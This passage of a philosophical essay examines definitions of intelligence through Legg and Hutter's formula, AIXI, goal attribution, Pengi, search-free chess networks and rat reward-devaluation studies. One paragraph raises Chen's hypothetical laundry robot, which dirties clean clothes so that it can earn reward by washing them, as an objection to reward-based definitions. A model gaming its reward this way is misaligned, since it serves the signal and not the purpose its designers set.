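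Leike and Hutter describe an extreme case, a table listing what the best possible policy would do after every possible series of observations in the first thousand steps. If later rewards count for little, an agent that only looks up its actions in this table will score almost as well as the original policy. The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle had used such possibilities to argue that a machine could seem intelligent without being so. Legg and Hutter reply that if an agent performs well in a wide range of environments, its inner workings do not matter.

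No one could build the table, because the number of entries grows exponentially with the number of steps. A defender of the planning definition can also object that filling it in required someone to plan. That is true of this table, but a trial-and-error process such as natural selection could fill in a smaller one without anyone looking ahead. Whether producing an impressive policy always requires planning at some stage is a factual question that the formula does not settle.

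### AIXI, the ideal planner

The policy with the highest score does plan. Hutter calls it AIXI. It uses the expected-value rule by which the woman chose her bicycle, except that nobody has told it how its world works. At each step it goes through the following procedure:

1. Consider every program that might be producing its observations and rewards, and discard those that disagree with what it has observed so far.
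2. Give each remaining program a weight of 2 to the minus its length.
3. For each available action, work out the expected total of future reward, averaged over these programs, assuming that it will keep choosing well afterwards.
4. Take the action with the highest total, observe the result, and start again.

*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains that AIXI learns by eliminating programs. Its beliefs about the world are the programs that remain.

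No computer can run AIXI. The weights depend on K, the length of the shortest program that produces something, and to find that program you have to rule out all the shorter ones. Some of these run for a very long time, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which will never finish. Even if K were computable, AIXI would have to look ahead through every sequence of actions and observations for an enormous number of programs at once. Looking far ahead was already infeasible for General Problem Solver, which had only one model to search.

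Defenders of the planning definition can cite AIXI, a planner that gets the top score even on a measure that ignores planning. But Leike and Hutter show that AIXI can plan perfectly and still behave stupidly. They build a reference machine that makes AIXI start out nearly certain that its first departure from some chosen policy will lead to zero reward forever. AIXI therefore follows the policy. While it does so, its observations are exactly what they would be in a harmless world, so it never finds evidence against its initial belief. It departs from the policy only if the reward it expects from continuing falls so low that it has little to lose.

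Suppose AIXI's task is to predict a series of zeros and ones, and the chosen policy gets one in three right. AIXI will keep to that policy, although tossing a coin would get half of them right. This is close to a counterexample to the claim that planning is sufficient for intelligence, because AIXI works out consequences flawlessly and still does worse than chance. A defender of the definition can fairly answer that planning well requires a good model and that AIXI was given an absurd one. But looking ahead doesn't determine what makes a model good or give an agent one, so the definition would have to include both what makes a model good and how an agent comes to have one.

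### Where the reward comes from

In the formula, the environment supplies the goal. Legg and Hutter wanted to set an agent any task without assuming that it understands language, so they gave it a reward signal, much as a trainer gives a dog treats. The agent always pursues reward, and the tester decides what earns it. This fits the orthogonality thesis, but it also means that the goal-achievement definition takes the goal as given, as the planning definition does. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent with no objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but say that its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical importance.

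Several of Chen's objections to defining intelligence as reward maximisation arise because people bring their own goals to a test. A child who dislikes marshmallows will do badly in an experiment that rewards children with marshmallows. In the same puzzle game, a machine may pursue only the score, while a person gives up some points to have more fun. The person's score then depends on how much they care about points as well as how good they are at getting them.

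The alternative is to count the rewards a person feels, but Chen points out that we have no good way to measure these or to compare them with a number inside a machine. A felt or internal reward can also be too easy to obtain. Chen imagines a laundry robot that gets its internal reward from cleaning dirty clothes and might start dirtying clean ones so that it can wash them. The robot would score very highly under the definition, though few people would call its behaviour intelligent.

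The laundry robot is a stronger objection to the goal-achievement definition than to Bostrom, who would say that the robot pursues a silly goal cleverly. Chen also objects that if we judge agents by the reward they collect at each stage, greedy agents will always look the most intelligent. This objection does not apply to Legg and Hutter's measure, which adds up reward over the agent's whole future, so the greedy agent at the foot of the slide scores poorly.

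### Who decides that a system has a goal

Legg and Hutter don't have to ask what an agent really wants, because the tester assigns the reward. Outside a test, someone has to decide whether a system is pursuing a goal at all. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton* summarises an answer given in 2016 by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of systems that learn from reward). Sutton took from the philosopher Daniel Dennett the idea that whether a system has a goal depends on how an observer can best understand it. On this view, a goal-seeking system is one that is more usefully understood in terms of its outcomes than its mechanism.

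Under Sutton's definition, a thermostat can have a goal for someone who lives in the house and none for a technician repairing it, and both people can be right. The resident does best to think of it as trying to keep the room at 20 degrees, which lets her predict that the heating will come on if she opens a window, without knowing anything about the wiring. The technician does better to think about switches and sensors.

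The blogger Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* offers a harder case. A robot moves forward and scans its surroundings with a camera. Whenever the amount of blue in the image passes a threshold, it fires a laser where the blue appears, then moves on. Anyone watching would say it wants to rid the world of blue things. Alexander then puts it in a room with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram. The robot ignores the projector and shoots at the hologram, without effect, every time it enters the room. If someone fits its camera with a colour-reversing lens, the robot does nothing to resist or correct for the change, and from then on it shoots at yellow things.

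Alexander concludes that the robot was following an instruction to shoot at whatever registers as blue, and never had the goal of reducing blue. The goal belonged to its builders, who may have wanted to fight enemies in blue uniforms. He considers whether the robot could have a more complicated goal, such as "minimise whatever your present visual system represents as blue, except holograms", but rejects this as fitting a curve too closely to the data. Giving the robot a human-level mind that can watch but not change the program doesn't affect what it shoots at, even if the mind is horrified to find itself shooting yellow things.

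Sutton's test gives different results for the robot in different rooms. Among ordinary blue objects, the supposed goal predicts quite well where the laser will point, but with the hologram or the lens, only the program does. Similarly, if someone holds a candle under the thermostat, the heating goes off and the rest of the room gets cold. It therefore seems better to treat having a goal as a matter of degree, which depends on how many ways circumstances can change while the outcome still explains what the system does. The thermostat copes with open windows and cold nights but not with candles, whereas the woman with the toothache would probably walk or ring the surgery if her bicycle were stolen and the buses were on strike.

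This fits the test of closing off one of the school leaver's routes to college. It also makes attributing a goal depend less on the observer, since the resident and the technician can agree about what the thermostat will do with a candle under it. How much robustness we demand before using the word "goal" remains a matter of convenience. The planning definition can set a stricter standard by requiring the system to represent the outcome and use that representation in choosing. Neither the thermostat nor the robot does this.

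### One number or many

Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept the goal-achievement definition but deny that general intelligence reduces to one non-arbitrary number. To produce a number, someone has to sort tasks into types, decide how much each type counts, and combine the results. One scheme might give a system a score of 3.56, and another, about as plausible, might give it a very different score. The two reference machines in the toy example were such schemes. Legg and Hutter hoped that program length would provide a neutral weighting, but Leike and Hutter's proofs are good evidence that program length alone does not.

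Chilson and Schwitzgebel also point out that few environments suit us. Almost any human plan fails at once in interstellar space, in the deep sea or inside the Earth's crust. We cannot detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads. Counting only the tasks that people care about biases the measure towards people, but there are many equally defensible ways to weight all possible tasks.

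Leike and Hutter prove that if we include every environment a computer could simulate, then for any two policies that behave differently, some environment rewards the first and punishes the second. For example, a beetle that keeps walking into a wall will outperform an engineer in an environment that rewards walking into walls. One agent therefore never does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, so we can't rank even seemingly clear cases without choosing how to weight the environments.

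So even to rank an engineer above a beetle, we have to ignore some environments or give them less weight. That is easy to justify here, because nobody lives in a world that rewards walking into walls. A hospital choosing between two diagnostic systems can likewise compare them on the illnesses its patients have. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument doesn't rule out comparisons like these, only a single scale for every purpose. The planning definition has the same problem, since a general who plans campaigns very well may be bad at planning a dinner, and nothing in the definition determines how much each should count.

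Chilson and Schwitzgebel's version also helps with Chen's complaint that a definition based on success in varied environments lets in too much. Chen gives the example of tardigrades, microscopic animals that survive freezing and extreme pressure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel require a system to *use information* to reach its goals. A tardigrade survives freezing because its body is tough, so its survival does not count. Another of Chen's examples, a jumping spider that changes how it hunts to suit its prey, does use information and gets some credit, which seems right.

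### Which goals can be rewards

The formula assumes that a goal can take the form of a number to maximise. Sutton's reward hypothesis makes this assumption general. It holds that we can think of everything we mean by goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true of an agent's preferences for this to hold. They consider rewards that depend only on the agent's latest experience, and prove that such a reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

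1. Given any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. (Completeness)
2. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. (Transitivity)
3. If it prefers an apple to a banana, it also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate. (Independence)
4. If it ranks the apple above the banana and the banana above the chocolate, there is some gamble between apple and chocolate that it finds exactly as good as a certain banana. (Continuity)
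5. Placing the same event before two possible futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that event. (Temporal γ-indifference)

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice in the 1940s. The fifth is new, and it fails for some ordinary goals. Suppose the woman wants to travel home from the dentist the same way she came, by bus if she took the bus and by bicycle if she cycled. A reward that depends only on the latest experience must give one fixed number to going home by bus and another to cycling home. If the bus has the higher number, she should take the bus home even after cycling there, and leave her bicycle behind. If cycling has the higher number, she should cycle home even after taking the bus, when she has no bicycle with her. If the numbers are equal, she should not care how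 she gets home. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, review an earlier theorem that in any finite world where the next state depends only on the present state and action, there is some way of dividing policies into good and bad that no such reward can express.

The solution is to let the reward also depend on whether her bicycle is outside the surgery. Bowling and colleagues show that if the reward may depend on the agent's whole history, the first four conditions are enough, though an agent or its designer may be unable to remember that much. Legg and Hutter's environments can already base rewards on the whole history, so they do not need the fifth condition.

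The first four do, because the formula still needs a single number. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that they exclude goals that an agent cannot compare, or cannot measure on a common scale, and recommends staying open to other ways of describing goals. Chen's example is hunger and tiredness, since no amount of food replaces sleep. The example is weaker than it looks, because people who get up early to cook a proper breakfast trade a little sleep for better food. A single number can represent this trade if each extra hour of sleep or helping of food is worth less than the one before.

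Choices between very different ways of living are harder to represent. Someone choosing between a job abroad and looking after an ageing parent may not prefer either one to the other. If she were indifferent, a slightly higher salary should decide it, but often it doesn't. Her preferences then fail the first condition, so no reward function describes what she wants. She may still think about the choice very intelligently, by finding out what each life would be like and asking which she could live with, but the formula has no V to score her with.

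## Pengi and a chess network that play without searching ahead

Legg and Hutter's formula would give a high score to a system that reached its goals without planning, but the formula cannot show that such a system could achieve much. In the 1980s, Agre and Chapman, two graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to build one. Their program, Pengi, plays a fast video game without making or following plans (Agre and Chapman 1987). If Pengi plays intelligently, planning is not necessary for intelligence.

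Pengi plays the game Pengo. Spector gives the rules in *Situated Activity*, a set of teaching notes. The player steers a penguin around a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it, and a bee that gets close enough kills the penguin. Both the penguin and the bees can kick a block, which then slides and kills any bee or penguin it hits.

### How Pengi chooses a move

Pengi's visual system picks things out by their role for the penguin at that moment, such as the-bee-I-am-chasing. A conventional program would instead give every bee and block a permanent name and keep a list of facts, such as that bee 23 is next to block 213. When the penguin in Pengi switches to chasing another bee, the-bee-I-am-chasing refers to the new bee, and everything Pengi can do about a bee it is chasing applies immediately. Agre and Chapman call this deictic representation, after the linguists' term for words like "this"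 and "here", whose reference depends on who is speaking and where. The visual system passes what it detects to a simple logic circuit, which picks the next action.

*What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) gives an example in which the penguin can't hit a certain bee with a single kick because no block lines up with it. But if the penguin kicks one block to the right, that block will slide into another and stop in line with the bee. A planner would work out four steps: go to the left of the block, kick it, go round to the top, and kick it again. It would then carry them out in order while checking that no bee had wandered off or disturbed the blocks.

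Pengi may make the same four moves for different reasons. Its visual system recognises the arrangement of the bee and the two blocks, and the circuit sends the penguin to kick the first block. When that block stops in line with the bee, the visual system recognises a simpler arrangement, and the circuit sends the penguin to kick the block at the bee. Pengi makes this last kick because it will probably kill the bee, not because it has reached step four of a plan, and it would do the same if the block had got there by accident.

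Agre and Chapman deny that Pengi ignores the future. Recognising that a block is in line with a bee is useful only because a kicked block slides in a straight line, so each arrangement implies a prediction. But Agre and Chapman worked out these predictions when they designed the circuit, and Pengi does not work them out during the game. A defender of the planning definition can therefore say that Agre and Chapman did the planning.

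Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, describes a smaller program, Blockhead, that copies a stack of lettered blocks without searching. With 45 blocks there are about 10⁵⁶ possible arrangements, so a program that searched through them would face the same exponential growth as the General Problem Solver. Blockhead's circuit has only 152 logic gates, yet it acts correctly in every arrangement. To dig out a block it needs, it puts a visual marker on the block, moves another marker up to the top of the pile, puts the top block on the table and repeats. It never registers which blocks are in the way, because that doesn't affect what it should do. Chapman calls Blockhead a trivial system for a trivial problem. As with the Tower of Hanoi, a person had to find the trick that makes search unnecessary.

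Pengi has goals even though it has no plans. It drops one line of attack when a bee gets in the way and takes up another when a chance appears, so it does much better than a thermostat on the test of closing off a route to the goal. This agrees with Minsky's view that a creature can pursue a goal without planning.

It is less clear that Pengi is intelligent. Agre and Chapman say that it plays "a pretty decent game" but does silly things in situations they had not yet wired it to handle. Chapman adds that it can play only this game, does not improve with practice and cannot cope with some kinds of novelty. Most people would probably credit its designers with the intelligence. By Carnap's standard, Pengi is a weak counterexample because it is a borderline case of what people ordinarily call intelligent, so evidence about people would count for more.

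### Plans as something people consult

In the report *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), which became a book in 1987, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman questions the view that plans come before actions and prescribe them at any level of detail. At Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, she videotaped pairs of people using a photocopier for unfamiliar jobs, such as making two-sided copies of a bound document. A computerised help system was built around an assumed plan for each job and displayed the instruction for the step the users seemed to have reached. It could detect only a few of their actions, such as opening a cover or pressing a button, so it could not tell when they had misunderstood. For example, when the same instruction appeared again, the designers intended users to repeat the step with the next page, but users could take it to mean that they had made a mistake.

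Suchman concluded that people consult plans as resources, but that plans do not determine what people do. Her best-known example is a canoeist who stops above rapids and plans a route down. Once in the water, the canoeist responds to the currents with practised skill and largely abandons the plan. The plan was still useful because it put the canoe in a good position for using that skill.

Agre and Chapman found something similar when they gave three people one sentence of directions from Agre's flat in Boston to a subway station about three blocks away. The directions didn't mention that the walkers would have to detour around a fence and cross a street, or that another street had no sign nearby. All three found the station without difficulty, filling the gaps by looking around and using what they already knew about streets.

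Three people are a very small sample, though the result fits the common experience of asking for directions. It shows that a plan is not enough by itself, and that people act sensibly on many points their plan does not cover. The three strangers would probably not have found the station without directions, so the result does not show that people could do without a plan. Chapman accepts that many tasks require people to make and use plans.

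### Intelligence as skill in a situation

These works suggest defining intelligence instead as skill at acting sensibly in one's situation. Planning is then one aid to that skill among others, such as practice, a note to oneself or a glance at the road. This definition fits ordinary use well because it covers the canoeist's paddling and the neighbour who cycles to the dentist out of habit, both of which the planning definition leaves out. But it is inexact, because it does not specify where one situation ends and another begins, or how to compare skill on a river with skill at Pengo.

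In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people's bodies and needs determine what stands out to them in a situation, and that they do not first take in neutral facts and then calculate which ones matter. A woman walking down a street notices the bakery if she is hungry, or the dentist's brass plate if she has a toothache.

In the objection from the origin of goals, human needs affect V(o), the value of each outcome in the rule for expected value. Dreyfus argued that they also affect s, the situation as the agent knows it. If he is right, the objection can be extended beyond its original premises, and a defender of the planning definition could no longer claim that needs only supply goals and don't otherwise affect planning. However, Dreyfus relied mainly on descriptions of experience rather than experiments, so his claim requires supporting evidence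 about how needs affect attention.

Pengi fits half of Dreyfus's account. Its visual system registers bees and blocks only in relation to what the penguin is doing, but Pengi has no needs, and its designers decided in advance what could be relevant. Dreyfus complained in a 2007 article that such a program cannot explain how people come to find new things relevant. Pengi does show that a system without bodily needs can pick out what is relevant, at least when people have already chosen the possibilities for it.

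Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, rejected the idea that Pengi is a new kind of system. Herbert Simon had helped to build the General Problem Solver. He and Vera argued that programs like Pengi are thoroughly symbolic. In their view, the-bee-I-am-chasing is a symbol because it stands for something in the game and the program acts on it, and Pengi has goals like any other problem solver. They also doubted that such programs could be extended to complex tasks. Clancey (1993), in a reply with the same main title, objected that the structures in a brain need not resemble the symbols that people write and read.

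Vera and Simon seem largely right about Pengi, since Agre and Chapman themselves describe its representations and goals. But a system can have symbols for its goal and situation and still choose actions by fixed responses, without working out what each action would lead to. So Vera and Simon's reply supports the role of symbols in intelligence better than the role of planning.

### Chess without search

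Chess is a harder test than Pengo because a good move often depends on what will happen several moves later. The strongest programs search through a very large number of possible sequences of moves. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (first circulated as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) asked how well a program could play without searching.

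Their program is a neural network, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set by training. The largest version has 270 million parameters. To train it, Ruoss and colleagues used ten million games from the chess website Lichess and a leading chess engine, Stockfish 16. For every legal move in every position, Stockfish searched for up to a twentieth of a second and estimated the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. Training then adjusted the parameters until the network's estimates came close to Stockfish's.

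During a game, the network estimates the chance of winning, Q(s, a), for each legal move a in the present position s. The program then plays the move with the highest estimate:

chosen move = argmaxₐ Q(s, a)

This looks like the rule the woman used to choose her bicycle, but the program replaces her sum over outcomes with one learned estimate and never generates the positions that might follow.

The program reached a rating of 2895 in blitz, a fast form of chess, against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data, so the program did not achieve this rating by memorising positions. It also played the whole solution correctly in 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8 per cent for Stockfish. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles began from a position in the training data.

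The chess network's rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that ratings from games against people and against programs may not be comparable, that people resign lost games while programs play on, and that programs punish occasional mistakes more severely. They limit the claim of grandmaster strength to games against people.

The program also had trouble finishing games it had nearly won. In one position it could force checkmate in three moves or in five, by different routes. It gave both routes the highest possible estimate, and since it has no memory of its earlier moves, it could start on one and switch to the other on the next turn. As a result, some winning games could end in draws or even losses. To solve this, the programmers had it consult Stockfish whenever its best five moves all had estimates above 99 per cent, so it did get occasional help from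 a search. The difficulty shows that a plan provides a reason to keep to one course when several are equally good, as well as foresight.

"Amortized" in the paper's title means that the search is done in advance and its results are used in many later games. Stockfish did the searching during training, and the network stores what it learned from the results in a form general enough for new positions. The network is a practical counterpart to Leike and Hutter's impossible table of best actions. A defender of the planning definition can argue that somebody or something else did the planning for this network, as for Pengi.

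### Looking ahead inside the network

The network might also plan. It processes each position in a series of layers, and during training it could have learned to use them to work through future moves. Ruoss and colleagues found that a small network with 16 layers solved 81.3 per cent of a set of puzzles, while one with the same number of parameters in four layers solved 40.5 per cent. This would fit step-by-step calculation, but more layers could help for other reasons.

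Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked inside a similar network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine normally combines its network with a search, but they studied the network alone. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network chooses the knight's move because of the rook's move, information about h4 should affect its choice before the knight moves.

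To test this, Jenner and colleagues used a method called activation patching. The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. They ran it on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board that called for a different move. They then copied the numbers for one square from the altered run into the original run and measured how much this lowered the log odds of the right move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives that move.

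When they overwrote the square where the player's second move would land (h4 in the example), the log odds fell by an average of 1.88 in the tenth layer, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. They excluded the altered square and the square where the first move lands from the comparison, since both matter for obvious reasons. Overwriting the most influential of the other squares lowered the log odds by 0.55, enough to reduce 50 per cent to about 37 per cent.

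They also found a connection that often carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first move. Setting this connection to zero changes one of about 1.5 million such numbers, but it lowered the log odds by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a probe, a simple program for reading a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. It identified the player's second move 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when they trained it on a copy of the network with random parameters.

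This is good evidence that the network looks ahead in some difficult positions, though the effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares alternatives, which planning requires. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves. Cruz also found that the network's look-ahead depends heavily on the position.

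Even when the network looks ahead, it may not act on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats these tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where the network's middle layers find the right move but its final output is a different one. It concludes that learned priors, roughly the network's expectations about what kinds of move are usually good, override the look-ahead. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines a newer, stronger Leela network that, without search, won all five games against a person rated above 2100.

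The strongest evidence of planning comes from a different game. In Sokoban the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Like Bylander's planning problems, Sokoban in general is PSPACE-complete. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned to play from rewards alone. Its programmers gave it no model of the game, and it did not learn from an engine that searches.

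Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They trained probes to read, for each square, whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. Together, the probes' outputs formed routes from boxes to targets, which appeared before the agent had made the pushes. In some levels, an obvious route appeared first, and then a longer one replaced it because the obvious route was blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five turns at the start, the routes predicted its later actions better.

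Bush and colleagues then used 200 specially designed levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one. The agent normally took the short path, so they changed its internal numbers to represent the long one instead. When they did this in the last layer, the agent took the long path and solved the level 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 27.8 per cent after random changes of similar size. In another 200 levels, they made it push a box the long way round 80.6 per cent of the time, compared with 4.1 per cent after random changes.

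These edits show convincingly that the internal routes guide the agent's behaviour. The evidence that the agent evaluates those routes is weaker, because it consists mainly of selected examples. Bush and colleagues also do not settle whether other kinds of agent would learn to plan in other environments.

### What should count as planning

A system can plan, under this definition, even if nobody wrote its model of the world by hand and its search isn't visible from outside. The Sokoban agent therefore plans, if Bush and colleagues have interpreted it correctly, and Leela's network probably does something close to planning in some positions.

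Planning by a teacher or designer should not count as the system's own planning. If it did, Pengi would be a planner because Agre and Chapman thought about sliding blocks when designing it, and a guide dog would be a planner because its trainer had a training schedule. Hardly any skilled behaviour could then be evidence against the definition.

Whether a system does its own planning also makes a practical difference. Suppose the rules of chess changed so that pawns could no longer capture. Stockfish could search for good moves under the new rule once somebody had corrected its list of legal moves. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained would keep estimating each move's value under the old rule until somebody retrained it. By contrast, Bush and colleagues give examples of their agent forming new routes when walls appeared and disappeared during a level.

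The chess network is still not a clear case of strong play without planning. Jenner and colleagues point out that it resembles Leela's in design and strength, so it may have learned to look ahead too. Pengi more clearly acts without planning, but it is too limited to be a clear case of intelligence. The best evidence that planning isn't necessary comes from people. The canoeist's strokes and the strangers' detour around the fence are sensible responses that nobody had planned, and they are typical of what people ordinarily call intelligent, so it is hard to maintain that every intelligent act involves planning. A defender can still claim that an intelligent being must be able to plan when habit and skill are not enough, which the canoeist and the strangers could do.

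## Rats and jays and how a bodily need becomes a goal

The woman who plans her trip to the dentist and the neighbour who cycles there out of habit look alike to an observer. One way to tell them apart is to change what the trip is worth. Suppose both have been going every Tuesday for treatment, and one weekend they stop needing it. The woman stays at home on Tuesday because she chooses by what the trip will bring her. If the neighbour sets off as usual, he is acting from habit.

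### Spoiling the reward

Psychologists run the same kind of test on rats. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, taught hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food whether or not they pressed. They then gave some rats an aversion to the lever's food and others an aversion to the free food. Experimenters usually create such an aversion by letting a rat eat the food and then injecting the rat with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered food. Those with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the others. A later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so the difference depended on which food the lever had delivered.

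Pressing the lever must not deliver food in the final test. If food came out, a rat could learn during the test that pressing now leads to something nasty. Without food, it has to combine two things it learned at different times, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now revolting. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains that an animal should pass the test only if it knows what its action brings and can weigh that outcome by its present needs. In the rule for expected value, the illness lowers V(o) and leaves P(o | s, a) unchanged.

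A rat that passes seems to be doing the simplest kind of planning, looking one step ahead with one action to consider. The test also avoids Chen's difficulty with the marshmallows, because it distinguishes an animal that acts to get an outcome from one that merely gets it. The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained would fail a similar test. If the aim of the game changed from checkmate to keeping one's queen as long as possible, the network would still estimate the chance of winning under the old rules until somebody retrained it.

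### From goal to habit

After long training, rats tend to fail the test too. They keep pressing for food that has lost its value, and psychologists then classify the pressing as a habit, an automatic response to the surroundings. Attempts to repeat this finding have not always succeeded, even in rats, according to *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*.

This is much harder to show in people. Only one published experiment had shown it when de Wit and colleagues wrote their paper. Its 31 participants pressed keys for two snacks, ate one until they no longer wanted it, and could then press for either. Those who had practised for three days kept pressing for the unwanted snack more than those who had practised for one day.

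Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits by extra practice, and failed every time. In one experiment, 74 Cambridge students learned to press foot pedals to avoid electric shocks. When a white rectangle appeared on the left of a screen, the student had to press the left pedal within three quarters of a second to avoid a shock to the left wrist. The right side worked the same way. Some students practised each signal twice and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist, told the student it was safe, and counted how often the student still pressed the pedal that had protected it. The extra practice did not strengthen the habit. Two of the other attempts repeated the experiment with the snacks.

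Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) also failed to detect habit formation in humans with a different test, in which a response that used to earn a reward starts to prevent it (*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*).

None of this shows that people lack habits. Pressing a pedal thirty-three times is very little practice compared with years of cycling the same route, and *Investigating habits in humans* suggests that a measurable change may take weeks or months of repetition. Its participants reported that their responses felt more automatic with practice. By contrast, in *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) worry that experimenters sometimes see habits where there are none. If the procedure has not made the reward less desirable, a participant who keeps pressing may still want it.

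The rats are the more instructive case for the planning definition. The same lever press can depend on its expected result early in training and stop depending on it later, so neither the action nor its success shows whether the rat planned it. The students' results suggest that people keep track of what a simple action is for, even after some practice. But the experiment made this easy, because the students had only just heard that one wrist was safe and had to remember it for only nine trials.

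### Tasting before wanting

In 1992 the psychologist Bernard Balleine found that hunger alone did not make rats press a lever more, even though they had learned that it brought food. He trained well-fed rats to press for a food they had never had before, then made them hungry and tested them with the lever no longer delivering food. According to Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, hunger did not detectably change their pressing. Only rats that had eaten this food while hungry pressed more. Likewise, rats trained while hungry and tested when full slowed down only if they had already eaten the food when full.

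Lopez and Paredes-Olay found the same pattern with thirst. They let some rats drink a flavoured solution while thirsty and others drink it when they had plenty of water. All the rats then learned, while not thirsty, to press a lever for it. In the final test, half the rats were thirsty and the lever delivered nothing. Thirsty rats that had previously drunk the solution while thirsty pressed more than the rest. When the lever delivered the solution again, the two thirsty groups pressed at similar rates, so the drink was about as rewarding to both. Only the rats that had already drunk it while thirsty had known in advance how rewarding it would be.

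To check whether those rats were just more excited by a box they associated with a good drink, Lopez and Paredes-Olay gave other rats two levers, each for a different solution. Every rat had drunk one solution while thirsty and the other while not. When the rats were thirsty and could choose between the levers, they favoured the one for the solution they had drunk while thirsty. General excitement doesn't explain this preference, because it would have affected both levers equally.

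The process these experiments reveal is called incentive learning. *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action* (Dickinson and Balleine, 1994) sets out a theory of how hunger and thirst control such actions. The state of the body determines how good the food will be, but the rat has to find this out by eating it. Illness works in a similar way. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes earlier experiments in which rats drank sugar solution and fell ill once. They went on pressing for it as before unless they had tasted it again and discovered that it now disgusted them. Adams and Dickinson's rats went through several rounds of eating and illness, so they had plenty of chances to discover this.

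In an important exception, the psychologist Robert Rescorla found that a single illness reduced rats' lever pressing and chain pulling even though they had not tasted the food again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that this happened because of how close the action was to the food. In Rescorla's apparatus, the lever or chain was the last thing a rat had to operate to get the food, whereas in theirs the rat also had to push open a panel.

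They tested this with thirsty rats that had to operate a lever and a chain in a fixed order to get sugar solution. Half the rats started with the lever and half with the chain. Some received the injection immediately after the session and others six hours later, too late to put them off the solution. The next day, the rats in the immediate group performed the later action less than the others did, but the earlier action just as much. In another experiment, all the rats fell ill immediately after the session, and half of them then tasted the solution again. Tasting it reduced the earlier action and had no further effect on the later one.

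Balleine and colleagues conclude that an aversion directly affects a rat's actions right beside the food, through simple association, while earlier actions depend on the value the rat has learned for the food by tasting it. So when a rat presses a lever less after illness, this is good evidence of planning only if the pressing is some way removed from the food.

Incentive learning complicates the objection from the origin of goals, which treats the goal as already in place before intelligence has any role. Balleine's hungry rat knew how to get the food and would have enjoyed it, yet it pressed no more than when it was full, because it had the wrong V(o). Looking ahead with that V(o) could not have corrected the mistake, but eating the food would have. An animal that sampled foods in different bodily states would therefore make better plans. Animals learn what is worth wanting, and they can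 be better or worse at learning it.

A defender can reply that the rat has only learned a fact about food, how good it is when one is hungry, which belongs in its model of the world along with the fact that levers produce pellets. On this view, the final goal is whatever makes eating good for a hungry rat, which the rat did not have to learn. The reply is reasonable, but it means that the final goal is something in the rat's body rather than the food.

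### Reward as a return to the set point

The neuroscientists Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose a formula for what goes on there. The body keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar close to a preferred level, the set point. They define the drive as a measure of how far the body is from its set points, and the reward of an outcome as the amount by which it reduces the drive. One version is

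drive = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + …)

reward = drive before − drive after

Each d is the distance of one variable from its set point. Keramati and Gutkin allow any power and root within certain limits. A fourth power and a square root are within those limits and keep the arithmetic easy, because with only one need the drive is the distance squared. Suppose the set point for energy is 100 and a meal adds 20.

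| Level before the meal | Level after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
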